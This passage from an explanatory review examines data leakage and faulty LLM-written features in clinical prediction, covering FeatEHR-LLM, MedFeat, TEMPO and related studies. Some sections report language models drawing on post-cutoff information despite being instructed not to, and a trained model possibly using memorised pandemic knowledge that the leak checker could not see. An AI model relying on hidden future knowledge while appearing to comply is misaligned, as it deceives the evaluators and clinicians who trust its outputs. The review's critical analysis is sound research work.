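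The published Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.03 are also too low. Every discharged patient whose predicted probability is below 0.5 adds more than 0.25 to the total squared error, so with 22% of patients discharged, the score must exceed 0.22 × 0.25, or about 0.055. Until the team explains the discrepancy, the collapse can't be attributed to masking.

The way Cho and colleagues selected notes may also leak the outcome. For patients who went home the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they excluded notes from the day before discharge onward. If Mr. Lindqvist had stayed until Saturday, his notes would run through Thursday and could include "second day after surgery", which would reveal that he hadn't gone home on Tuesday but wouldn't be caught by a list of discharge words. However, the team also describes the input as notes from the day of surgery only,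 which would avoid the problem. The simplest remedy is to use the same cut-off for every patient, such as 18:00 on the day of surgery.

A model that used only tabular data reached an AUROC of 0.95, and procedure codes were among its most important features. Cho and colleagues find this clinically plausible, and the type of operation surely affects how long patients stay. But Albu and colleagues warn that hospitals generally use procedure codes for billing and may enter or revise them after discharge. The tabular model therefore needs the same check on timing as the notes.

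### What dates and word lists miss

A date filter removes Tuesday's note about Mr. Lindqvist but keeps Monday's plan. A list of forbidden words can remove "home tomorrow", but it would probably miss "wife bringing his clothes at 10" or "two weeks of tablets sent up from pharmacy". A language model can easily turn these phrases into the feature "ready for discharge: yes", which reveals the planned discharge even though the phrases contain no forbidden words.

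Masking single words can also leave the meaning intact. In an example from Cho and colleagues, masking removes only the word "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". Most readers could guess the missing word, and the team acknowledges that a language model might too.

A longer list of masked terms catches more cues but also removes useful facts. In hospital notes, "dc" can mean "discontinue" as well as "discharge", so masking it in "dc catheter" hides a sign of recovery. The Irvine team masked "tomorrow" only near discharge terms because phrases like "repeat blood test tomorrow" don't reveal discharge. If most of the masks are in the notes of patients about to leave, a model can still predict discharge by counting them.

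### Asking a language model to ignore the future

Developers might prefer to give a language model the whole record and tell it to ignore everything after 18:00. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested a similar instruction outside medicine. They had two Qwen models rank companies by future stock returns, estimate athletes' salaries and predict court decisions. The events had already happened, so the models might remember the outcomes from their training data. Zhang and Stadie gave the models a cut-off date in the prompt and told them to use only earlier information.

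Even so, 2.1% to 12.7% of the claims in the models' answers relied on later information, depending on the model and task. Court cases had the lowest rates. One model had a rate of 5.4% for stocks. At that rate, an answer with ten independent claims has a 43% chance of containing at least one leak. Giving the models search results with a strict date filter raised the rate in four of six comparisons, and it reached 18.2% for one model's salary estimates.

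Zhang and Stadie then trained the models to respect the cut-off. For each question, a model wrote several answers, and a checker counted the claims that postdated the cut-off. If any answer in the group contained such a claim, each answer received a reward of

r = exp(−0.5n),

where n is its number of late claims. A clean answer scored 1 and an answer with one late claim scored 0.61. Accuracy counted only once every answer in the group was clean. This reduced the rate of late claims to between 0.6% and 3.7%.

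The count misses knowledge that a model uses without mentioning. One trained model scored 0.625, where 0.5 is chance, when ranking stocks around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The untrained version scored 0.476 on questions from 2026, which were too recent for it to know the answers. Zhang and Stadie interpret the difference as real predictive ability, but the trained model may have used what it knew about the pandemic.

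In most hospital projects, later information in the prompt is a greater danger than memorization, although models may have memorized parts of public datasets. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the complete test results and observations of 96 heart patients and had them make decisions as of earlier points in each stay. In 51.2% of the decisions before the final one, the models explicitly relied on results that didn't exist yet. The rate ranged from 21.6% for the best model to 83.9% for the worst. The prompt named the decision time, but the published summary of the prompt doesn't mention an instruction to ignore later results, so the experiment doesn't show how well such an instruction would work.

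When the team gave the models only the information available at each point, 4.3% of the cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis contained a claim about a result that wasn't available yet. This figure is a share of cases and the 51.2% is a share of single decisions, so they aren't directly comparable, but withholding later results clearly helped.

Ordinary scoring against the final diagnosis would have missed the problem. When the models saw complete records, 90.9% of their earlier decisions already named the patient's final diagnosis, compared with 87.4% when they saw only what was available at the time. But Chen and colleagues' AI judge considered 41.9% of the decisions made with complete records defensible on the evidence at the time, compared with 69.7% of those made without the later results.

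Their detection method would also work for generated features. The team gave every item in the record a random four-character code and had the models cite the codes they used. A program could then find citations of future items without interpreting the text. It found such citations in 52.8% of decisions, close to the AI judge's figure. Both figures are minimum estimates, because a model may use an item without citing it.

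### Testing for leaks, step by step

Before any notes reach the language model, developers should limit the record to what staff could see at prediction time, 18:00. They should date laboratory tests, such as Mrs. Varga's C-reactive protein, by the time of the result instead of the time of the sample. If somebody corrected a value on Wednesday, a prediction for Monday has to use the value recorded on Monday. When Chen and colleagues weren't sure of an item's timing, they assumed the latest plausible day, so that any mistakes would withhold information instead of leaking it. Diagnosis codes without a time should go at the end of the stay. Chen and colleagues cite a review by Ramadan and others in which 37 of 92 MIMIC studies used codes finalized after discharge to predict outcomes of the same stay.

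Albu and colleagues recommend testing this step by processing a complete stay at once, then again in stages, using only the data available at each prediction time. Both runs should produce the same features. A language model may give slightly different answers each time, so developers should also repeat the staged run to see how much the values vary by chance.

Developers shouldn't give the language model the discharge date or length of stay, or use either to choose what goes in the prompt. DALL-M's reference articles had this problem, and the Irvine team's selection of notes may have had it too. Developers can check by training a model on only the number and dates of each patient's notes. If it predicts discharge almost perfectly, the selection probably reveals the label.

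**The data should be split by patient and date.** If Mr. Lindqvist has a second operation, both stays must be in the same set, either training or test. Test patients should also come from a later period than training patients, because the hospital will use the model on future patients. Developers should write and adjust their prompts using training patients only. The split can noticeably change the score. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) predicted three-year survival in ovarian cancer using data from 14 studies. The AUROC was 0.682 when each test set was a whole study that the model hadn't seen, and 0.717 when patients from the same study could be in both sets.

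**Any single feature that predicts too well needs inspection.** If "ready for discharge" has an AUROC of 0.93 by itself, while all the other features together reach 0.80, somebody should read the text behind its value for perhaps 50 patients. Albu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bloodstream infection. If its most important feature is a history of such infections, the current infection may have entered the history by mistake.

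Developers can test whether a prediction model depends on suspect text by removing that text and rerunning the experiment. It is safer to remove whole sentences than single words, and to remove them from both training and test notes. The language model must then generate the features again, because the old values still contain the removed information. Developers also need to compare the result with a run that removes the same number of random sentences. If the AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.79 without the suspect sentences, but only to 0.87 without the random ones, the prediction model depended on the suspect text.

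### What software and guidelines can catch

Korkmaz's bioLeak, a free R package, automates some of these checks. It can keep all of a patient's rows on the same side of a split, find near-duplicate patients and flag columns that nearly copy the label. Because it works on tables, it could flag "ready for discharge" as predicting the label too well, but it couldn't trace the value to Tuesday's note.

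Checking columns one at a time can also miss a less obvious leak. Korkmaz added a noisy copy of the outcome and two other leaky columns to the ovarian cancer data, and the AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.810. The noisy copy scored 0.54, well below the 0.9 at which the software flags a column. That score corresponds to an AUROC of 0.77 for the column alone, which many legitimate features could reach. A joint test of all the columns detected a problem, but that test can also flag legitimately predictive features.

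Information from the future is harder still to detect. One of the package's tests checks whether a model predicts the real labels better than shuffled ones. In simulations with 100 patients and some legitimate signal, the test was positive for 65% of datasets that contained a future measurement and 57% of those with no leak. With 1,000 patients, it was positive for every dataset. The test can show that a model has found a pattern, but not whether the pattern depends on future information. Korkmaz cautions that the package cannot prove there is no leakage.

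Under the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, researchers should define every predictor, including how and when they measured it, and report any steps that kept the people assessing predictors from knowing the outcome. The same requirement should apply to a language model that generates features.

PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies. It has 34 questions, 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating one, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review that used the tool. Another review, *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, explains that the tool's section on predictors covers whether they are available when the model is meant to be used, and its section on analysis covers data leakage.

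A reviewer can't answer those questions from the column name "ready for discharge" or from the time the language model produced the value. Researchers need to report which notes the language model received and when the last of them became visible to staff.

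## Language models that write feature code: FeatEHR-LLM and MedFeat

FeatEHR-LLM and MedFeat both have a language model write code that computes patient features. The model receives the column names and descriptions, some summary statistics and the prediction task, but no patient's record. Researchers then run the code on the real records. A reviewer can read the code to see which measurements a feature uses and what is done with them. This makes the feature easier to examine than a column named "ready for discharge", which doesn't show what text its values came from.

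The language model writes code that works only with recorded measurements, so it can't invent a patient's heart rate. But the code may contain logical errors, such as mixing up units, using measurements from the wrong hours or applying a formula with no medical basis.

Such mistakes appear even in published code. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked a benchmark's code for 55 clinical calculators against the original medical sources and found more than 20 errors. In one calculator, the misspelled name "liver_diease" silently removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. Another used 548.66 instead of 584.66 as the molecular weight of bilirubin, which would shift converted values by about 6%. A calculator for insulin resistance multiplied where it should have divided to convert units.

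*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) shows code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, that counts one component twice. If a patient scores 2 for eye opening, 3 for speech and 4 for movement, the correct total is 9, which indicates a moderate injury. Counting movement twice gives 13, which indicates a mild injury, and a range check would accept it because the scale runs from 3 to 15.

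Some logic errors don't affect predictions. If the code multiplies every patient's value by the same wrong constant, the order of the patients stays the same, and a decision tree picks a different threshold. The mistake won't show up in AUROC until some of the data arrive in another unit.

### A clean run with the wrong result

*FeatEHR-LLM* includes a function for urine output in intensive care, a sign of how well the kidneys work. According to the accompanying explanation, high variability may indicate unstable kidney function. The code averages the absolute change from each reading to the next and ignores the time between readings.

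In a hypothetical example, one patient's output falls from 100 to 40 mL per hour over six hours, dropping by 10 each hour. Another patient's output alternates between 70 and 50 mL per hour over the same period, starting and ending at 70.

| Nurses record output | Steady fall | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 10 | 20 |
| Every 2 hours | 20 | 0 |
| Every 3 hours | 30 | 20 |
| At the start and end only | 60 | 0 |

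The alternating patient looks more variable with hourly readings but perfectly stable with readings every two hours, while the patient with the steady fall then looks variable. That second patient may be in serious trouble, but "variability" is the wrong name for it, and the score rises as nurses check less often. If nurses check the sickest patients most often, those patients get lower scores for the same decline.

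The code runs without an error for both patients and always returns a believable number. Dividing each change by the hours between readings would give 10 for the steady fall under every schedule. That wouldn't help with the alternating patient, whose swings don't appear in the record if the nurses take readings every two hours.

### How FeatEHR-LLM generates features

FeatEHR-LLM works in two stages. In the first, for each variable, it sends the language model the name, unit and summary statistics and asks for five functions that go beyond the mean, minimum and maximum. Each function comes with a clinical rationale. In the second stage, the model proposes 20 clinical questions, such as how severe a patient's metabolic dysfunction is, and lists the variables it could use to answer each one. It then writes five functions per question.

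The system runs both stages five times. For the PhysioNet 2012 challenge dataset on deaths in intensive care, which has 35 variables, this produces up to 35 × 5 × 5 + 20 × 5 × 5 = 1,375 features. The training patients include only about 1,240 deaths.

Intensive care measurements arrive at irregular times, so the team wrote helper functions for the model to use. One returns all of a variable's readings with their times. The others, available only in the second stage, count gaps in the measurements, flag outliers and report whether a variable is rising, falling or unstable.

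Even a helper function can give results that depend on the unit of measurement. The instability helper divides the standard deviation by the mean. For a temperature that alternates between 36 and 40 °C, the result is 5.3%, but the same readings in Fahrenheit give 3.6%. With a cut-off of 5%, the same patient would be classed as unstable in a hospital that records Celsius and stable in one that records Fahrenheit.

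The time window is safer because, for the PhysioNet 2012 and MIMIC-III tasks, the functions receive only the first 48 hours of each stay, so carelessly written code can't use later data.

### What the checks verify

The published algorithms check only whether the code works, although the paper describes its loop as including validation. The system discards a function with a syntax error or, in the second stage, one that doesn't return a single number. The algorithms send no results back to the language model, so later rounds add more features without correcting the earlier ones.

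*SymboLLM-FE* (2026) describes another system that writes feature code. It reports that 92.6% of the generated code runs and takes this as a sign of high reliability. The urine function would count as a success by that measure because it runs.

FeatEHR-LLM's own example of a second-stage feature has a more dangerous fault. Its question about metabolic dysfunction mentions both high and low blood sugar, but the code gives no points for low glucose itself. It gives 5 points if the last glucose reading is above 200 mg/dL, 3 if it is above 150, and 2 more if the readings include outliers. It also gives up to 5 points for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. A patient whose only glucose reading is 30 mg/dL, low enough to cause a seizure, gets the same glucose score as a healthy person and 5 points fewer than a patient whose only reading is 210.

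The prompt also forbids the function from returning a missing value, so if nobody measured glucose or lactate, the function must return a default such as 0. An unmeasured patient therefore looks the same as one with normal results, even though the downstream model, LightGBM (a boosted-tree program), can handle missing values.

The FeatEHR-LLM team warn about faulty logic themselves. They write that hallucination can affect the generated features, that the risk may grow at higher temperatures, and that "plausible but incorrect feature definitions" may encode unsafe assumptions while still looking interpretable. They recommend that clinicians or other experts review the features before use. (The team set the temperature to 1.0, which favors variety.)

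Reviewers can do this without reading every line. A clinician could invent six patients, including one with very low glucose, one with no readings and one whose readings are in mmol/L, and write down the score each should receive. A program then runs the function on all six. Krohn-Grimberghe wrote tests for every calculator in the audit, and a single test patient with liver disease is enough to expose the misspelled name.

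Developers can also prevent some errors by putting the published formula in the prompt. Krohn-Grimberghe raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 questions by giving it the specification of each calculator. This helps with established scores, but "metabolic dysfunction" has no published formula for the model to copy.

### Good rules for one dataset, bad for another

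Language models get the logic right much more often in some subjects than in others. In *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, Lim and Yoon (2025) tested six models, all now old and most of them small, on eight public datasets. They checked whether each model could pick the most important variables, say whether each variable raises or lowers the chance of the outcome, and choose a sensible threshold. GPT-3.5 was good at picking variables for a dataset on credit risk but much worse at identifying the direction of their effects. Adding description or examples didn't always help, and sometimes made the answers worse.

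Their example of a bad rule predicts diabetes when glucose is at most 100 and insulin at most 10, although diabetes raises glucose. With thousands of training patients, a downstream model would learn to treat the rule as evidence against diabetes, but with only four it might not.

Lim and Yoon then had GPT-3.5 write ten sets of rules for each dataset and scored each set on its variables, directions and thresholds. Keeping only the best three sets, or dropping the worst three, gave a relative improvement in AUROC of up to 10.52%. The largest improvement was on the credit data with four training examples, where AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.578. On the diabetes data, where GPT-3.5's rules were already good, the change was between −0.1% and +1.4%.

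The real benefit is probably smaller, because the published improvement for each dataset uses whichever of the two filters did better on the test data. Lim and Yoon also derived the correct variables, directions and thresholds from the datasets themselves, which a developer with only four labelled patients couldn't do. They suggest that experts could supply these instead. An expert who knows that diabetes raises glucose can reject the bad rule without any data.

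### Six points over a simple baseline

FeatEHR-LLM tested the features on eight prediction tasks from four public intensive care datasets. It started with four statistics for each variable (mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum) and added each method's features in turn. One competing method was tsfresh, a software library that computes many standard statistics from any series of measurements without using medical knowledge.

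| Task | Four statistics | With tsfresh | With FeatEHR-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, PhysioNet 2012 | 0.836 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| Sepsis, PhysioNet 2019 | 0.864 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Death, MIMIC-III | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.941 |
| Death, eICU | 0.818 | 0.820 | 0.838 |
| Respiratory failure, 12 hours, eICU | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.785 |
| Shock, 12 hours, eICU | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0.775 |
| Respiratory failure, 48 hours, eICU | 0.780 | 0.846 | 0.841 |
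| Shock, 48 hours, eICU | 0.847 | 0.860 | 0.868 |

FeatEHR-LLM had the best AUROC on seven of the eight tasks. Its largest gain over the four statistics was 6.1 points, for respiratory failure at 48 hours, but tsfresh gained 6.6 points on that task. Averaged over the eight tasks, FeatEHR-LLM gained 3.0 points and tsfresh gained 2.1, so tsfresh's standard statistics achieved about 70% of FeatEHR-LLM's improvement.

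The 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap on every task. Because both methods made predictions for the same test patients, directly estimating the difference between them would be more precise. Seven wins out of eight suggest a real but small advantage.

The other language model systems in the comparison, CAAFE and FeatLLM, were at a disadvantage because they could build features only from the four statistics, which don't show the order or timing of the readings. FeatEHR-LLM and tsfresh had the readings themselves, so they could add information missing from the four statistics.

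An ablation suggests that the elaborate clinical questions contributed little. Removing the second stage changed AUROC by at most 0.9 points on any task, and on one task AUROC rose slightly. Removing the single-variable functions lowered AUROC by up to 8.8 points. It fell from 0.825 to 0.737 for respiratory failure at 48 hours and from 0.925 to 0.838 for sepsis. Most of the benefit seems to come from summarizing one variable at a time in many ways, which tsfresh also does.

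The team also had the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, estimate each patient's risk directly. On 1,000 test patients per dataset, its AUROC for sepsis was 0.622, compared with 0.925 for the downstream model using FeatEHR-LLM's features. For deaths in MIMIC-III, the figures were 0.882 and 0.956. Gemini was evidently much more useful for writing code than for predicting risk, although a stronger model would probably narrow the gap.

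### The best of 100 useless features

Developers who generate many features usually keep those that raise AUROC on a validation set, a group of patients set aside for making such choices. Suppose a language model proposes 100 features, none of which helps, and the measured gain of each has a standard error of 0.01. The largest of the 100 measured gains will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above zero, so the best feature will appear to raise AUROC by about 0.025. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one feature appears to raise AUROC by 0.02 or more is about 90%.

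The best of 10 useless candidates would appear to gain about 0.015, and the best of 1,000 about 0.032. The best candidate's code may be flawless and its rationale convincing, since the language model wrote a rationale for every candidate.

*LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (Thompson, Ştefănescu and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples. The system it describes starts with 20 sets of 15 features. In each generation, it keeps the best three sets, creates four by mixing features from existing sets, and has GPT-5.6 Luna write 13 new ones. After nine generations, it has tried more than 150 sets and returns the one with the highest validation score.

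On a heart disease dataset of 918 patients, the winning set raised validation accuracy by 9.01% but did not change test accuracy. These percentages are consistent with correct predictions rising from 111 to 121 among the 138 validation patients and staying at 120 in the test set. On a dataset of eucalyptus trees, validation accuracy rose by 20.29% but test accuracy fell by 6.76%.

The problem nearly disappeared in datasets with more than 40,000 rows, where the gains in validation and testing differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. It also didn't affect every small dataset. On data from 686 heart attack patients, the gain was 3.49% in validation and 3.90% in testing.

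**The remedy is a test set that isn't used in the search.** Developers first choose the features, the downstream model and its settings, then score the result once on patients they haven't used for anything else. On average, a useless feature won't improve that score. If the team dislikes the result, changes the features and tests again, the test set has become another validation set, and the team needs new patients for the final test.

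A shorter search and fewer options also help. In *LongAgent* (Wang, Guitton and colleagues, 2026), the language model chooses up to ten variables, a time window and one of four summaries (mean, median, 5th or 95th percentile). An ordinary program then computes the result, so the model writes no formulas. The window always ends at the time of the outcome, so the model can't include later measurements. The model sees the scores of all its earlier attempts and may make up to 30 evaluations. The team scored these by cross-validation within the training data and set aside 20% of the people for a final test.

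Wang and colleagues found that LongAgent's average error on 360 artificial datasets was 0.9% lower than that of a simple rule-based search. On real sensor data from 1,084 people who regularly rated their fatigue, the two methods performed about the same. LongAgent's features explained 2.12% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 2.08% for the rule-based search. The final test matters because the earlier validation scores may well have looked better.

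### MedFeat's feedback loop

*MedFeat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model much more feedback than FeatEHR-LLM does. It first trains a downstream model on the original columns and uses SHAP to measure how much each column influences that model's predictions. It then draws two groups of about three columns each, favoring influential ones, and asks GPT-4o to write a new feature from each group.

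MedFeat's prompt names the type of downstream model and describes the patterns that model does not easily learn. Logistic regression needs added features to capture curved relationships and combinations of columns, while XGBoost can learn many of these without them. The prompt also lists earlier features that succeeded or failed, with an instruction to propose features unlike the failures. MedFeat retrains the downstream model with each new feature and uses whichever version performs better. It stops after three rounds and only about six proposals, then scores the result once on a separate test set.

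MedFeat tests so few candidates that it has much less opportunity than a search of 150 sets to find a feature that scores well by chance. But the risk also depends on how strict the acceptance rule is, and the paper gives two versions. In the text, a feature must raise the validation AUROC by at least 0.01, while in the printed algorithm, a feature can be accepted even if it lowers the AUROC by up to 0.01. If the measured gain has a standard error of 0.01, the better of two useless features would be accepted 29% of the time under the first rule and 97% of the time under the second.

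Because scores are this noisy, a feature with a true gain of 0.01 would fail the stricter rule half the time, and the memory of failures in the prompt would then steer GPT-4o away from similar ideas. Zhang and colleagues removed other parts of MedFeat to measure their contribution, but they did not test removing the memory, so its net effect is unknown. Removing the SHAP guidance lowered AUROC by 0.013 to 0.024 on three tasks.

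One of the published features multiplies age by a score for the deprivation of the patient's neighborhood. GPT-4o's code first rescales both columns from 0 to 1 using the lowest and highest values in the table. The explanation GPT-4o generated is that this reduces bias from differences in scale, but the scale of a column doesn't affect tree models, and the prompt included instructions to avoid "trivial interaction" and "naive scaling" for XGBoost. MedFeat kept the feature because it raised validation AUROC from 0.736 to 0.758.

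The rescaling contains an error that no test in the paper would catch. MedFeat runs the code separately on the training, validation and test tables, which the team describes as a way to prevent leakage. Suppose ages in the training table run from 18 to 104. Mrs. Varga, who is 71, gets (71 − 18)/(104 − 18) = 0.62. In a later table where ages run from 18 to 98, she gets 0.66. If her doctors submit only her row, the lowest and highest ages are both 71, and the code divides zero by zero. The feature becomes a missing value, which XGBoost accepts without raising an error.

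The ranges barely differ in large tables, so the published results probably still hold. At the bedside, however, the feature would be missing for every patient. The code should save the lowest and highest training values and reuse them, as the team did for OpenFE, a competing method.

### Gains that tuning erased

Zhang and colleagues tested MedFeat on five tasks with data from Oxford hospitals, MIMIC-IV and a survey of older Americans. Its best result was in predicting deaths within 24 hours among Oxford inpatients, where XGBoost's AUROC rose from 0.686 to 0.740.

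These scores used XGBoost's default settings. When the team tuned the settings, the same model reached 0.840 without any new features and 0.847 with them. Tuning alone gained almost three times as much as MedFeat had with the default settings, so on this task MedFeat's features had mostly compensated for a badly configured model. Plain logistic regression reached 0.837 with default settings and no new features.

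After tuning, XGBoost gained between 0 and 0.007 on the five tasks. Logistic regression gained 0.013 to 0.020 on three tasks, did not change on one, and lost 0.007 on the other. These results fit the team's reasoning about the two kinds of model. They also show why developers should tune the model without generated features as carefully as the model with them.

### Later years and other wards

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of distribution shift, but both tests were milder than they sound. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no AUROC values for them.

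To test MedFeat on later years, the team built the features and trained the model on Oxford data from before January 1, 2020, then applied both unchanged to patients from 2020 to 2024. For comparison, they trained a model without the features and retrained it every year on all earlier data. MedFeat's performance was steadier and higher in most years, while the retrained model's dropped sharply in 2021.

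The pandemic makes this a serious test of performance over time, although the hospitals, columns and definitions stayed the same. The two models also differed in two ways. One had the new features and was not retrained, while the other lacked them and was retrained each year, including on pandemic patients. The retrained model's performance dropped in 2021, just after the 2020 data joined its training set, so the older model may have held up because it was not retrained. Testing a pre-2020 model without the new features would show whether that was so, and testing a yearly retrained model with them would complete the comparison.

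In the second test, MedFeat generated features from MIMIC's intensive care patients in Boston, and the team used those features to predict deaths among general inpatients in Oxford. Across five runs, the features improved AUROC and made it vary less.

Patients on an ordinary English ward differ greatly from those in an American intensive care unit. But the team trained a new XGBoost model on the Oxford patients, so only the feature definitions had to transfer. The new model could learn how a feature such as unstable vital signs relates to death in Oxford, and could leave out a feature that didn't work there. This is good evidence that the feature definitions are reusable, but it doesn't show that a model trained in intensive care would work on a general ward. Testing that would require applying the Boston model to Oxford patients unchanged.

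Neither test changes how often staff take measurements, though such a change would alter a feature like the urine function. Developers can simulate less frequent measurement by deleting every second reading from the test records and rerunning the code. If the feature's average changes greatly, the feature depends on how often staff take measurements.

### When the model behind a feature changes

Saved code will compute the same shock index for Mrs. Varga next year as it does today from the same data. SNOW's tumor percentages and FLAME's support scores require a call to a language model for every new patient, and the model may change between calls.

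*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) points out that a supplier can update a hosted model without any change to the hospital's own software. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI's models on identical materials science prediction tasks over 18 months and found that one update in November 2024 changed a model's error sharply within a day.

Murin compared two sizes of GPT-5.4 using the same notes and prompts, with the temperature at zero. The smaller model put 44% of its reasons for admission into vague categories such as "other", and the larger one put 26% there. A downstream model trained on the smaller model's column and then given the larger model's would face a distribution shift even though the patients were the same. An update between versions of the same size might change less, but a hospital can't assume it will.

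Suppliers also withdraw models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For 42% of these mentions, the supplier had already retired the model or would do so within two years of publication.

Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote FeatEHR-LLM's functions, on June 1, 2026. Anyone who saved the functions can still run them, but nobody can repeat the process that produced them. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4's retirement for October 23, 2026. This affects DALL-M more, because without GPT-4, new patients can't get values from the same source as the patients in the training data.

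Code can't replace a model that reads notes, so features drawn from notes will always need new calls to a model. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend reporting the exact version of that model and, where results must stay reproducible, using one with downloadable weights and archiving them. A hospital that depends on a hosted model could save 200 notes with the model's original answers and resubmit the notes whenever the version changes. If many answers differ, the hospital has to refit the downstream prediction model before using the new version.

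Saved code also needs monitoring, because the data it reads can change. If a hospital's new laboratory system files lactate under another name and leaves the old column empty, a FeatEHR-LLM function written as instructed would return 0 for every patient, including those in shock, without producing an error. A weekly count of zeros in each column would catch this.
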